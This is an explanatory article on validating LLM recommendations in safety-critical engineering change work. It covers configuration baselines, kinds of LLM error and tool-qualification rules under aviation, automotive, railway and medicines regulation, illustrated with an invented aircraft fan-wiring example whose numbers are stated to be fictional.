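# Validating LLM-Generated Recommendations in Safety-Critical Engineering

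## Engineering changes, baselines and what an LLM recommends

Companies that design aircraft, cars, trains and medicines keep an approved description of every product and change it only after a formal review. Engineers at some of these companies now use large language models (LLMs) to help prepare the changes. An LLM may propose a substitute for a part that has gone out of production, assess whether a design meets a clause of a standard, or list the drawings that a change affects. Each output recommends an engineering decision, which a person or a board must still accept or refuse. Validating a recommendation means finding out, before it affects the design, whether it is right and whether its reasons hold.

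Wrong recommendations from an LLM tend to be as well written as right ones, so careful reading alone is a poor test. Much of the method for catching them comes from configuration management, the decades-old discipline of keeping a product and its documents in agreement.

### How a controlled change works

Configuration management starts from a baseline. *Configuration Baselines*, an article by Metcalf, Hallenbeck and colleagues in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, describes a baseline as a formally approved snapshot of a system's attributes at one point in its development. It recommends leaving an existing baseline unedited and using it as the starting point for the next change.

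A project usually has several baselines. The functional baseline records what the system must do, and the allocated baseline records which element must do which part of it. The product baseline comes last and is the most important one for a product already in manufacture or service. In NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*, it covers the item's physical characteristics, selected functional characteristics and the tests that each unit must pass in production. Many engineers use the term slightly more broadly to mean the approved set of requirements, drawings, parts lists and documents that defines a product at a given point and changes only through a controlled process.

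*Engineering change*, a survey of the academic literature, defines a change as an alteration to parts, drawings or software that the organisation has already released, whatever its scale. The usual account of the process has six steps:

1. Someone raises a change request.
2. Engineers look for possible solutions.
3. They assess the risk and impact of each solution.
4. A change board selects a solution and approves it, or turns the request down.
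5. The organisation carries out the change.
6. It reviews how the change went.

Most of the technical work is in the third step. Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIC*, describe change-impact analysis as tracing an initial modification to the components, interfaces, requirements, verification evidence and documents connected with it. A new pump, for instance, may need a different bracket and seal, a repeat pressure test and a new page in the maintenance manual.

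The board, which NASA calls the configuration control board, consists of people who can commit the teams they represent, under a chair with authority over changes to the programme. NASA distinguishes major changes from minor ones. A major change has a significant impact, for example because it requires refitting products already delivered, or because it affects safety, cost, the baseline specification, compatibility with neighbouring products or operator training. A minor change corrects or modifies documents or processes without affecting whether parts are interchangeable. Classifying a change requires knowing what it affects. If the impact assessment misses an affected item, that item stays wrong, and the change may be classified as minor and get a lighter review than it needed.

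After approval, document controllers release new revisions of the affected documents, which supersede the old ones, and the product baseline includes the change. Release also sets effectivity, meaning the products, serial numbers or dates to which a revision or part applies. If a company fits a new pump from the forty-first train onwards and leaves the first forty unchanged, both pump drawings remain valid, each for its own trains. The organisation also keeps a record of every proposed change from start to finish, including the board's decision and its reasons.

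In practice, the early steps are often the weak ones. *Using digital twins for managing change in complex projects* (2024) reports that teams carry out the second and third steps poorly and consider a very limited range of factors, so the impacts of a change emerge at the sixth step instead of before approval. Madachy, Snoderly and colleagues, in *Configuration Management*, list the related pitfall of leaving some affected disciplines out of change control. LLM tools are mostly aimed at these early steps. Companies have good reason to want help there, but the existing checks that could catch a bad recommendation are also weak.

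### What an LLM does, and what retrieval adds

An LLM is a program that computes which fragment of text is likely to come next in a given text. It builds an answer by adding a fragment and repeating the computation. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions, and then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model can then summarise a specification, compare two requirements or draft a justification for a part substitution. Many current systems can also call other software, such as a search engine or a calculator, while producing an answer.

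A company's wiring specification is normally confidential, so an LLM's training text probably did not contain it. If an engineer asks for a limit from that specification, the model can still produce a number of a believable size, with a clause reference in the right format, because it predicts text rather than looking the limit up. That is a hallucination, a statement presented as fact that neither the supplied sources nor the world supports. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, count hallucination as a fundamental risk because an undetected false statement can compromise a design, its documentation or its compliance data. They also describe "prompt brittleness", where a small change in the wording of a question can alter the answer substantially, often in unexpected ways.

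Retrieval reduces the first of these problems. Before the LLM answers, a search program searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question and adds them to the text the LLM receives. Someone must have prepared the collection in advance, typically by splitting each document into passages and building a searchable index of them. The LLM can then draw on the company's actual specification, and a reviewer can read the same passage. Otten and colleagues note that retrieval also helps when a full set of specifications exceeds the amount of text an LLM can take in at once.

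Retrieval cannot by itself establish that the passage applies. Two revisions of the same specification contain nearly the same words, so a search that ranks passages by their resemblance to the question may well return the old one. The index has to hold each document's revision status and effectivity, and the search has to use them. Splitting documents into passages can also separate a table of limits from the note that restricts it to single wires.

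### Where current tools enter the process

One use of LLMs in engineering changes is finding the written requirements that a change affects. In *DRILS*, Ramesh and Peranandam (2026), both at General Motors, present a system of several LLM agents (programs in which an LLM carries out a task in steps) that takes a change request and proposes the set of affected requirements. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) presents ProReFiCIA, a tool for the same job with extra stages that refine and filter the first answer. The argument for using an LLM is that requirements depend on one another in ways that shared keywords don't reveal. In the 2025 paper's example, a change to a dual-launch arrangement affects every launch requirement that relies on it, including those that don't name it.

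*LOGIC* is a wiring benchmark built on synthetic aircraft electrical designs, and it gives the LLM a narrower job. Conventional software compares two revisions of a design and lists every difference. The LLM then selects the differences that the engineer's request refers to, or abstains, selecting none. Finally, conventional software traces the consequences of the selected differences through a graph of connected parts. Because selection and tracing are separate steps, Shoaib and colleagues can tell which one caused a wrong impact report.

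Commercial tools reach further into the process, by their vendors' own account. Siemens' *From engineering change to BOM execution* describes an agent for parts lists (bills of materials, or BOMs) inside Teamcenter, the company's software for managing product data. According to Siemens, the agent can analyse dependencies, identify affected assemblies, replace a part everywhere it occurs and start a formal change, and it asks a person to confirm updates to the parts list. The sample command is "Create an ECN to replace this part and show impacted assemblies" (an ECN is an engineering change notice). Such a tool both recommends changes and carries them out, with only the human confirmation in between. Siemens gives no error rates in the description.

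IBM (2025) announced agents for its requirements and planning tools, with availability planned from 14 October 2025, under the principle "AI recommends, human decides".

Less has been published on compliance documents. Otten and colleagues suggest that LLMs could check manuals and other documents for completeness, compare them with regulatory requirements and gather the evidence that a product is ready for release. The paper does not measure how well any system performs these tasks. The same completeness checks seem an obvious fit for a technical data package, the bundle of drawings, models, specifications and parts lists that a supplier needs to build an item.

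### Two jobs with one name

Engineers use the word "validation" for two different jobs, and confusing them leads to bad arguments on both sides.

One job is output verification, which means checking each recommendation independently before anyone relies on it, such as whether a wire is thick enough for a particular fan on a particular aircraft. The other is to show that the system producing the recommendations is fit for its use. An organisation needs a set of test cases with known answers, a limit on acceptable errors and a statement of the tasks and conditions that the tests cover. IBM's design principles include both jobs. A human decides on each recommendation, and IBM says it separately gathers evidence through verification and validation that the automation is accurate, reliable and useful enough.

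Testing the system and checking its individual recommendations cannot replace each other. If a system answers 97 of 100 test questions correctly, an engineer cannot tell from that score whether a particular new recommendation is correct. A run of correct recommendations is also weak evidence that the system is reliable. If a system is wrong one time in ten, and its errors are independent, the chance of ten correct recommendations in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so a team could easily see such a run in its first two weeks and conclude that the tool is safe.

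An organisation that checks every output thoroughly still has reason to test the system, because checks miss some errors. A wrong recommendation that passes every check and is accepted is an escaped error. For a given quality of checking, more errors escape when more wrong recommendations reach the checkers. Evidence about the system can also justify lighter checks on each output. This is the purpose of tool qualification, which formally shows that a tool is dependable enough for people to rely on its output without fully verifying it.

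The organisation similarly keeps two distinct things under control: the product baseline, which defines the product, and the validated configuration, which defines the AI system. The validated configuration is the exact combination of model version, prompts, settings, document index, tools and checkers that passed acceptance testing. It includes prompts because of the brittleness that Otten and colleagues describe. A well-meant rewording of the instructions can produce a system whose behaviour nobody has tested.

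The product baseline and the validated configuration of the AI system can change independently. When a supplier replaces the model behind a tool, the validated configuration no longer matches what is running, even though no drawing has changed. When the board approves a new fan, the product baseline changes but the AI system does not. A new revision of a company specification is harder to handle, because the design must now meet the new revision while an AI system held in its tested state still has the old one in its index. Freezing the system does not protect it against this form of drift (the gradual departure of a system or its inputs from the tested conditions). Someone has to update the index, and that update is itself a change to the validated configuration.

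### Six kinds of error

A check that catches one kind of error in a recommendation can be useless against another. The cases below are invented, except the fifth, which follows an example from *LOGIC*.

1. Invented source or value: a compliance finding cites clause 9.4 of a brake standard that ends at clause 9.3.
2. Misapplied constraint: a recommendation takes the tightening torque for a dry bolt and applies it to a lubricated one.
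3. Superseded revision: a finding on a railway signal relies on an issue of the company standard that a later issue has replaced.
4. Omitted constraint or affected item: an edit to a parts list replaces a pump, and the maintenance manual keeps the old pump's service interval.
5. Scope wider than the request: an engineer asks about moving one connector pin, and the impact report also covers an unrelated change of wire gauge in the same design revision.
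6. Sound conclusion with false reasons: the LLM recommends a suitable steel for a bracket and credits the choice to a fatigue test that nobody ran.

The word "hallucination" fits only the invented clause and the invented fatigue test. The torque for the dry bolt is a real figure, and a reviewer who looks it up in the table will find it. A limit from a superseded revision is, strictly speaking, also a misapplied constraint, since it is a real limit used where it no longer applies. It gets its own entry because it has a specific remedy, which is to compare the cited revision with the register of current documents.

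Omissions are probably the hardest of the six to see, because the reviewer has to identify the missing item from another source, such as a checklist, a connection diagram or long experience of pumps. Every statement in a report with excess scope may be true, and the wire gauge may really have changed, but the request did not authorise anyone to act on that change. The reviewer also has to separate the relevant impacts from the irrelevant ones.

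The sixth kind is harmless for the bracket itself, since the steel is suitable, but the reason goes into the record along with the decision. NASA lists the rationale for each decision among the products that configuration management should keep, and its status records support later change decisions and investigations of design problems. Five years later, an engineer who wants to use the same steel in a more heavily loaded bracket may rely on the fatigue test.

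### A wiring change

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers, including the current limits. Nobody should use them to choose a wire.

An aircraft has an electric cooling fan on its 28 V supply. The manufacturer has stopped making the fan, and the replacement draws 8 A instead of 3 A. A single 4 m wire carries current to the fan in a bundle with other wires, where it loses heat less easily than it would on its own. The current returns through the aircraft's metal structure. In American Wire Gauge (AWG), a smaller number means a thicker wire.

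| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Current drawn by the old fan | 3 A |
| Current drawn by the new fan | 8 A |
| Existing wire | 22 AWG |
| Existing circuit breaker | 5 A |
| Permitted voltage drop | 1.0 V |
| Limit for 20 AWG, revision C of the wiring specification (superseded) | 9 A |
| Limit for bundled 20 AWG, revision D (in force) | 7 A |
| Limit for bundled 18 AWG, revision D (in force) | 10 A |

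An engineer asks an LLM with retrieval which wire the new fan needs. The LLM recommends 20 AWG and cites the 9 A limit in revision C of the company wiring specification. The recommendation doesn't mention the voltage drop (the part of the 28 V lost on the way to the fan and back) or the breaker, which cuts the circuit when the current is too high for too long.

The answer fails against revision D because 8 A exceeds the 7 A that a bundled 20 AWG wire may carry, although it is within revision C's limit of 9 A. The LLM has invented nothing, and a reviewer who opens the cited passage in revision C will find the 9 A limit there. But the passage doesn't mention the breaker, whose 5 A rating is below the new fan's normal current, or show whether the voltage drop stays within 1.0 V.

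## Deciding how much assurance each use needs

An engineer who receives the 20 AWG recommendation could treat it as a first guess and size the wire herself from the current specification. She could instead open the cited passage, find the 9 A figure and sign off. Or her company could connect the LLM to its design software and let it enter the gauge directly into the drawing. The LLM and its answer are the same in all three cases, but the risk is very different. A company therefore has to decide how it will use the output before it can decide how much evidence it needs about the LLM.

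### Four questions about a use

In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) presented *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. In it, EASA (2026) argues that assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk.

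The paper has no legal force, and the word "may" leaves room for exceptions. But the older rules for software tools follow much the same logic, which comes down to four questions:

1. What is the intended use?
2. How bad is the harm if an output is wrong and nobody notices?
3. Who or what will rely on the output?
4. Does someone verify every output, fully and independently?

The intended use has to be narrow. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) gives an example from medicines manufacturing, where staff investigate every deviation from a procedure. One tool finds and summarises old deviation reports that may be related to a new deviation, so that a person can investigate. Another determines the probable root cause from the same reports. Both could run on the same model, but evidence that would justify relying on the summaries gives almost no support for relying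 on the root causes. EASA suggests that authorities also ask what a system should not be used for.

Harm should be judged by an error's effect on the finished product. A one-word error in a document, such as the wrong wire gauge, can overheat a wire bundle in an aircraft. Otten and colleagues propose three grades of impact for LLM uses in engineering. Impact is low if the consequences are minimal or reversible, medium if mistakes can propagate into later steps, and high if the LLM directly influences the system's design or behaviour, or the use of sensitive or compliance-relevant data. They also consider the frequency and scale of use, which is sensible, since a 1% error rate produces on average one error every ten months at ten uses a month, but 100 errors a month at ten thousand.

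Engineers can easily underestimate how much people will rely on an output, because others may reuse it for a different purpose. An engineer may ask for a list of affected drawings only to orient herself. If somebody later attaches the list to the change request, the change board will probably treat it as the impact assessment.

EASA's paper doesn't define "fully" or "independently". A reasonable reading is that full verification means checking every statement that matters and looking for omissions. Independent verification means starting from controlled documents, calculations or tests, without relying on the passages and reasons the LLM supplied. An engineer who only confirms the 9 A in revision C has not verified the output fully or independently.

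If the answer to the last question is yes, the company can leave the LLM unqualified and put its effort into the verification. If the answer is no, the company has to qualify the LLM. If it can't, it has to restore the verification, narrow the use or do the job without an LLM.

### How the software-tool rules work

Safety standards have classified software tools for decades. Three families of rules are relevant here, and they differ enough that the same tool can need qualification in one industry but not in another.

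In aviation, DO-178C is the guidance that authorities use for approving airborne software, and DO-330 is its companion on tools. A project must qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. LDRA's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, a guide from a company that sells verification tools, lists the three criteria for deciding how demanding the qualification must be:

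- Criterion 1 applies to a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- Criterion 2 applies to a tool that automates a verification step and could miss an error, if the project also uses the result to justify dropping or reducing other verification or development work.
- Criterion 3 applies to a tool that could miss an error but doesn't replace any other work, such as a program that checks code against a style rule.

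The project combines the criterion with the software's level, which ranges from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to D (a failure would be minor). The result is one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the most demanding.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
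| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1, the tool's developer has to work about as rigorously as the developer of Level A software. At TQL-5, the user writes down what the tool must do on the project and tests that it does it, largely without evidence about the tool's internal workings. According to LDRA, authorities want this done again for each project, hold the company that uses the tool mainly responsible, and don't accept a certificate from a test house such as TÜV instead.

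Car makers use ISO 26262, under which engineers rate two properties of a tool in its particular use. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool cannot introduce an error into a safety-related item or leave one undetected, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the surrounding process will prevent or catch the tool's wrong output, TD2 if confidence is medium and TD3 if it is lower than that. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

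- TI1, or TI2 with TD1, gives TCL1, and the tool needs no qualification.
- TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2.
- TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3, which calls for the strongest evidence.

ISO 26262 gives four methods for qualifying a tool: evidence from past use, evaluation of how the developer built it, validation by testing, and development to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool used on the most safety-critical items, it recommends validation and development to a safety standard more strongly than the other two.

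IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, sorts tools by what they produce. So does EN 50716, the European railway software standard that replaced EN 50128 in 2023. A T1 tool produces nothing that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one in the code. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the code. For T2 and T3 tools, the project assesses how far it relies on the tool and how the tool might fail. For T3 tools, the project also needs evidence that the tool meets its specification, or another effective way to control its failures.

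### Why an LLM is hard to qualify

All these routes need a description of correct output precise enough to test against. According to LDRA, DO-330 requires the tool's operational requirements to be verifiable, consistent and detailed enough to show that the output corresponds to the activity the tool replaces. A requirement such as "identify every requirement that this change affects" is easy to write, but an LLM will sometimes fail to meet it, and DO-330 does not specify what failure rate would be acceptable.

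For some questions the company has no reference answer either. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gave an LLM a small engineering model in which a vehicle must stop from 100 km/h within 10 m, and asked where the 10 m came from. The LLM correctly reported that the engineering model gave no derivation and that the stop would need a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can deliver. It worked this out from general knowledge, because the engineering record held only the figure. Ji argues that another tool or another prompt could produce a different account, and that the record wouldn't show which was right. Ji tried one LLM on one model and didn't run that comparison, but a tester can't mark an answer about the reasons for a design decision if nobody recorded them.

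From TQL-1 to TQL-4, DO-330 also calls for evidence of how the developer specified, designed and verified the tool. An assessor can trace a function in conventional software from its requirement to the lines of code, but cannot do the same for an LLM, because its behaviour comes from training. TQL-5 avoids this problem because the user treats the tool largely as a closed box. It is the most plausible level for an LLM, but the operational requirements are still a problem. So is prompt brittleness, because a test passed with one wording is weaker evidence of how the LLM will respond to another.

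The ISO 26262 methods have similar problems. Evidence from past use provides little assurance once the model version or its use changes, and vendors replace their models every few months. Most customers can't examine how the vendor trained the model, and no vendor of a large general-purpose LLM is known to have developed one to a safety standard. The remaining method is validation by testing, which again requires the company to define a correct answer.

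Ladkin (2025) takes the strictest position on IEC 61508. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, he argues that LLM-written code that goes into a product cannot satisfy Part 3 of the standard, which has more than 50 documentation requirements, and that it cannot satisfy DO-178C or ISO 26262 either. His objection is that evidence about the code's development is missing. LLMs have improved a great deal since he wrote, but a more capable model doesn't supply that evidence.

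New standards may help companies qualify AI tools. Workshop slides from June 2026 by ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, list a draft ISO 22440 on AI and functional safety, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. They also list ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation document on AI that the committees plan to publish at the end of 2026. Until such documents settle how to qualify AI tools, a company will usually find it easier to qualify a small deterministic checker that tests the LLM's output than to qualify the LLM.

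### Three uses, classified

The tool rules say little about how independently a tool acts, because older tools did only what a user told them to do. Otten and colleagues propose four levels of autonomy for LLMs in systems engineering, modelled on the levels of driving automation:

- Level 0, assisted: the LLM improves material that the user supplies and stays within that context.
- Level 1, guided: it proposes ideas of its own, and a person must approve each one.
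- Level 2, supervised: it carries out a defined task, such as generating a set of requirements, while people monitor it and step in when necessary.
- Level 3, fully automated: the organisation uses the output directly, without a human check.

Otten and colleagues combine these levels with the three grades of impact to classify risk as minimal, low, medium or high. EASA also numbers its AI levels from 0 to 3, but defines them differently. An LLM that generates a whole set of requirements is at level 2 in Otten and colleagues' scheme but probably still at EASA's Level 1, which covers support for a person who makes the decision. A company that writes "Level 2" in a procedure should specify which scheme it means.

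The table applies the rules to three uses on a project with the most critical class of software. None of the standards mentions these uses, so the classifications are judgements, and an assessor could disagree with some of them.

| Use | DO-178C, Level A | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 and EN 50716 | Otten and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting requirements that engineers fully review | No qualification | TI2, TD1: TCL1 | T1 or T3, depending on the reading | Medium risk |
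| Proposing links between tests and requirements, with sample checks | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if other work stops | TI2, TD2 or TD3: TCL2 or TCL3 | T2 | Probably medium risk |
| Closing compliance items without review | TQL-4 if other work stops | TI2, TD3: TCL3 | T2 | High risk |

When an LLM drafts requirements, the level of assurance looks easy to decide under DO-178C. The LLM can insert an error, but engineers verify each requirement anyway, so the project doesn't need to qualify the tool. The same is true under ISO 26262 if the company can defend its claim of high confidence in the review. The IEC 61508 tool classes fit this use badly. The standard's examples of T1 tools include text editors and requirements tools that generate no code, but those tools store what a person typed, while an LLM writes the requirement. A programmer will turn that requirement into code, so the LLM contributes indirectly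 to the code and could count as T3.

How much checking an LLM's proposed links between tests and requirements need depends on how the links will be used. Suppose a project has 200 requirements and 300 tests, and an LLM proposes 400 links between them. If the project uses the links to find untested requirements, a false link is the dangerous error, because it can make an untested requirement look tested. A missing link tends to get noticed, since the requirement appears to have no test and somebody investigates. Checking all 400 proposed links is then fairly good protection. But if engineers later use the same links to decide which tests to repeat after a change, a missing link can cause them to skip a test they need. To rule out missing links, a reviewer would have to consider all 60,000 possible pairs of requirement and test.

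The last use fails on every question in the procedure. An LLM reads the evidence, decides that a design meets a clause and marks the item closed, and everyone downstream treats the clause as satisfied. The moderate ratings of TQL-4 and T2 are misleading because both schemes reserve their toughest classes for tools that can put errors into the code, and both are written on the assumption that a verification tool does a definable job repeatably. An LLM that closes compliance items is exercising engineering judgement. A company can't qualify it for that with present methods and should return the decision to a person.

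### A wire is not software

The fan's wire doesn't appear in any of the tables above. DO-178C deals with airborne software, and other documents extend DO-330 to complex electronics and aeronautical data. A wire gauge is part of the aircraft's approved design. In the EU, a design organisation produces such data under the airworthiness rules known as Part 21, which require it to check independently that the design complies. Nobody can look up a TQL for a program that suggests wires. (Cars may be different, because ISO 26262 extends its tool rules to system and hardware development.)

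A design organisation can still borrow the reasoning, since DO-330 is meant for use in other fields too. Here the intended use is to propose a wire gauge for a stated load, and the possible harm is an overheated wire in a bundle. The answer is used in the drawing, the workshop and later modifications. If a second engineer takes the limit from revision D, calculates the voltage drop and checks the breaker, the company doesn't need to qualify the LLM, but the LLM then saves only a little typing.

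### What EASA has proposed so far

EASA's 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities explicitly covers AI tools that approved organisations use. It calls for a risk-based filter for each field of aviation to decide which of those tools need qualification. EASA hasn't yet published such a filter for design offices. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show "AI-based tools" as a strand of work separate from the agency's rulemaking and its concept paper.

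The concept paper is the more ambitious of those two documents. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. It adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, as well as operations in which the human user may be absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, reports that EASA explicitly includes LLMs but would allow ready-made models only under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance. The paper is draft guidance and is not binding. Most of it concerns AI used in operation by pilots, controllers or maintenance staff, so a design office can take ideas from it but can't rely on it to decide whether its own LLM is acceptable.

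The rulemaking is narrower for now. NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025, contains specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says they respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on the previous issue of the concept paper, which covers machine-learning applications at Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the proposal as a generic framework and the first step of the rulemaking. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each field of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that this work was still under way, while developers at EASA's own event were demonstrating tools to assist with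 certification. Design offices therefore still work under their existing duty to verify the design.

### The exclusion in medicines manufacturing

European medicines regulators took a stricter approach. In July 2025 they published a draft Annex 22 to the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. According to Drapeau, the draft covers only machine-learning models that are static (they don't adapt during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). It excludes generative AI and LLMs and states that "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies may use LLMs in non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for confirming that each output is suitable.

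IFPMA (2026), which represents pharmaceutical manufacturers, suggests that generative AI could propose content for trend analyses and for reports that regulators require. Whether this use is critical depends on the document. A specification used to decide whether a batch is acceptable is hard to call non-critical, regardless of who or what wrote it.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is now reconsidering the exclusion. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to meeting notes from EMA (2026). The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to the workshop announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the 2025 consultation had suggested support for allowing LLMs. EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails (software that blocks or flags unacceptable outputs) can stop hallucinations and wrong recommendations, and what evidence would prove that reliability. It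 also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

Brendan Cuddy chairs the inspectors' group responsible for the draft. In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), he said the drafting group would decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models and towards a model's impact on quality and patients. Drapeau found no final Annex 22 as of 11 August 2026 and reports that the group's work plan aims for a final text in the fourth quarter. EMA does not appear to have adopted the change since, so the exclusion remains the published draft position.

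Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had put AI-generated specifications and production records into use without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA relied on an existing regulation about the duties of quality units, so it did not need a rule about AI.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and an internal engineering assistant is usually not one of them. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or the safety of critical infrastructure. An LLM that recommends a wire for an aircraft is not a component of the aircraft, and Annex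 III does not list product design.

The same LLM may become high-risk if its use changes, for example if a company builds it into a product to perform a safety function. In aviation, the Act applies mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, so the detailed requirements would come from aviation rules. A tool that also monitors the engineers and evaluates their performance could fall under the employment entry in Annex III, and a safety component that helps run an electricity grid could fall under the infrastructure entry. The software vendor IntuitionLabs, citing the European Commission's service desk, says high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

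The Act also has duties for general-purpose models, but these fall on the companies that develop them. For a manufacturer that only uses such a model in its design office, sector rules on verification will generally matter far more than the AI Act.

### Authoring tool, exclusion or middle course

The case for treating an LLM as an ordinary authoring tool is that engineering organisations have never qualified their word processors. They verify what their engineers write, because anyone can make a mistake. Qualifying an LLM would take months, the vendor may soon withdraw the qualified version, and the same people could spend that time checking designs. EASA's principle supports this position where verification is full and independent. Assurance then depends entirely on the review, which must also catch fluent errors of a kind that human authors seldom make.

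Excluding LLMs from critical uses makes most sense for decisions where errors would be hard to detect later and serious for the patient or passenger. Drapeau doubts that the draft ban will survive but gives some good arguments for it. A user can't show that an external model never saw the test cases in training, can't assume that the model's explanation accurately describes its computation, and may not learn when the vendor changes the model. Without evidence that the model is reliable, allowing its use means trusting the reviewer, and few companies have measured how many errors their reviewers miss. Compliance with a ban is also simple to check, and an organisation under schedule pressure will find a ban much harder to get around than a promise of careful oversight.

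Supporters of a risk-based approach reply that determinism is a poor measure of safety. A deterministic program with the revision C limit in its table will recommend the wrong wire every time. Drug companies already validate processes that vary by nature, such as potency tests that use living cells, by setting limits on the variation and monitoring it. Drapeau notes that the FDA, in its draft guidance of January 2025, assesses whether a model is credible for a defined use, and that even draft Annex 22 allows lighter testing of a model in exchange for heavier human review. But somebody must still show that the guardrails and reviewers work. EMA was asking experts for that evidence in the summer of 2026, which suggests that it didn't yet have enough.

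For the uses classified above, these positions conflict less than their supporters suggest. An unqualified LLM can write requirements that engineers fully verify, but for now it should not close compliance items without review. The main dispute is over partial review, as with the test links. The risk-based approach is right for those cases in principle, but a company that takes it has to produce the evidence itself.

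### When the tool is supposed to save review effort

Companies mostly buy these tools to save time, and it matters whether they save it on preparing work or on checking it. Suppose a design change takes four hours to prepare and two hours to check. If an LLM cuts preparation to one hour and the check still takes two, the company halves the total time and can argue that verification is as thorough as before. If the check shrinks to half an hour because the LLM's report is clear and well referenced, the company has begun to rely on the LLM. On a software project, that would be a reason to ask whether DO-178C now requires tool qualification.

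Even an unchanged check may protect less than it used to. The engineer who spent four hours preparing the change had to read the specification, and she might have noticed the breaker while reading it. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers leave an error in 5% of the changes they prepare and checkers catch 80% of the errors, so that 1% of changes go through with an error. If the LLM's drafts contain an error 15% of the time, the same checkers would let 3% through with an error. To get back to 1%, they would have to catch about 93% of the errors, so the company would need better checking than before, although it had hoped to need less.

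EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A company that claims its staff fully check the LLM's output can test that claim fairly easily. It lists the steps a checker carried out before the tool arrived and marks each one that she now skips or performs using only material the LLM selected. The company is relying on the tool at every marked step, regardless of its written procedure. If the business case for buying the tool counts reduced checking as a saving, the company has already planned to give up full verification and should classify the tool accordingly.

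## Recording how a recommendation was produced

Suppose a company accepts the 20 AWG recommendation, and three years later a mechanic finds a scorched wire bundle behind the fan. An investigator will want to know which revision of the specification the LLM received, what the engineer checked and why she accepted the answer. By then the vendor has probably retired the model, the company has updated its document index, and the engineer may have left, so the investigator can only work with what the company saved when it accepted the recommendation.

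A trace record is the stored evidence needed to reconstruct a recommendation and its checks. Any LLM output proposed for the product baseline needs one, and the record should exist before the reviewer starts work. An engineer who only asks an LLM to explain an abbreviation doesn't need one.

### The fields of a trace record

Each field below is there because somebody will later ask a particular question.

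| Field | What to store | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer's exact words, any attachments, her name and the date | What did she ask, and what did she leave out? |
| Product baseline identifier | The baseline that was in force | Which design was this advice for? |
| Model and prompt versions | Exact model version, standing instructions, version of the document index | Was this the system that passed acceptance testing? |
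| Settings | Randomness, length limits, number of passages to retrieve | Could a changed setting explain a changed answer? |
| Passages retrieved | Full text, document number, revision, status and effectivity | Did the LLM receive the right information? |
| Tool calls and results | Every search, calculation or database query, with inputs and outputs | Did this number come from a calculation or from the LLM? |
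| Claims | Each separate statement in the recommendation, with its cited source or "none" | Which statements still lack evidence? |
| Checker verdicts | Pass, fail or not run for each claim, with the checker's version | What did the company actually check? |
| Reviewer's decision and reasons | Name, date, decision, and the sources she used herself | Who accepted this, and on what grounds? |
| Change number | The resulting engineering change, or "none" | Where in the product did the advice end up? |

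Software should record the model, settings, passages and tool calls automatically. Engineers under time pressure won't copy settings by hand, and a record typed from memory is poor evidence.

The passages need the most care. The record should hold their text, not just a link into the document index, because the index will change. *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025) describes a useful pattern, a database of aviation regulations under development at the German Aerospace Center. Each entry has a unique identifier, the document's name and date, the page, and references to related passages. It also records whether a person has verified the entry and what that person found. The example structure has no field for effectivity, so a manufacturer would have to add one for its own specifications.

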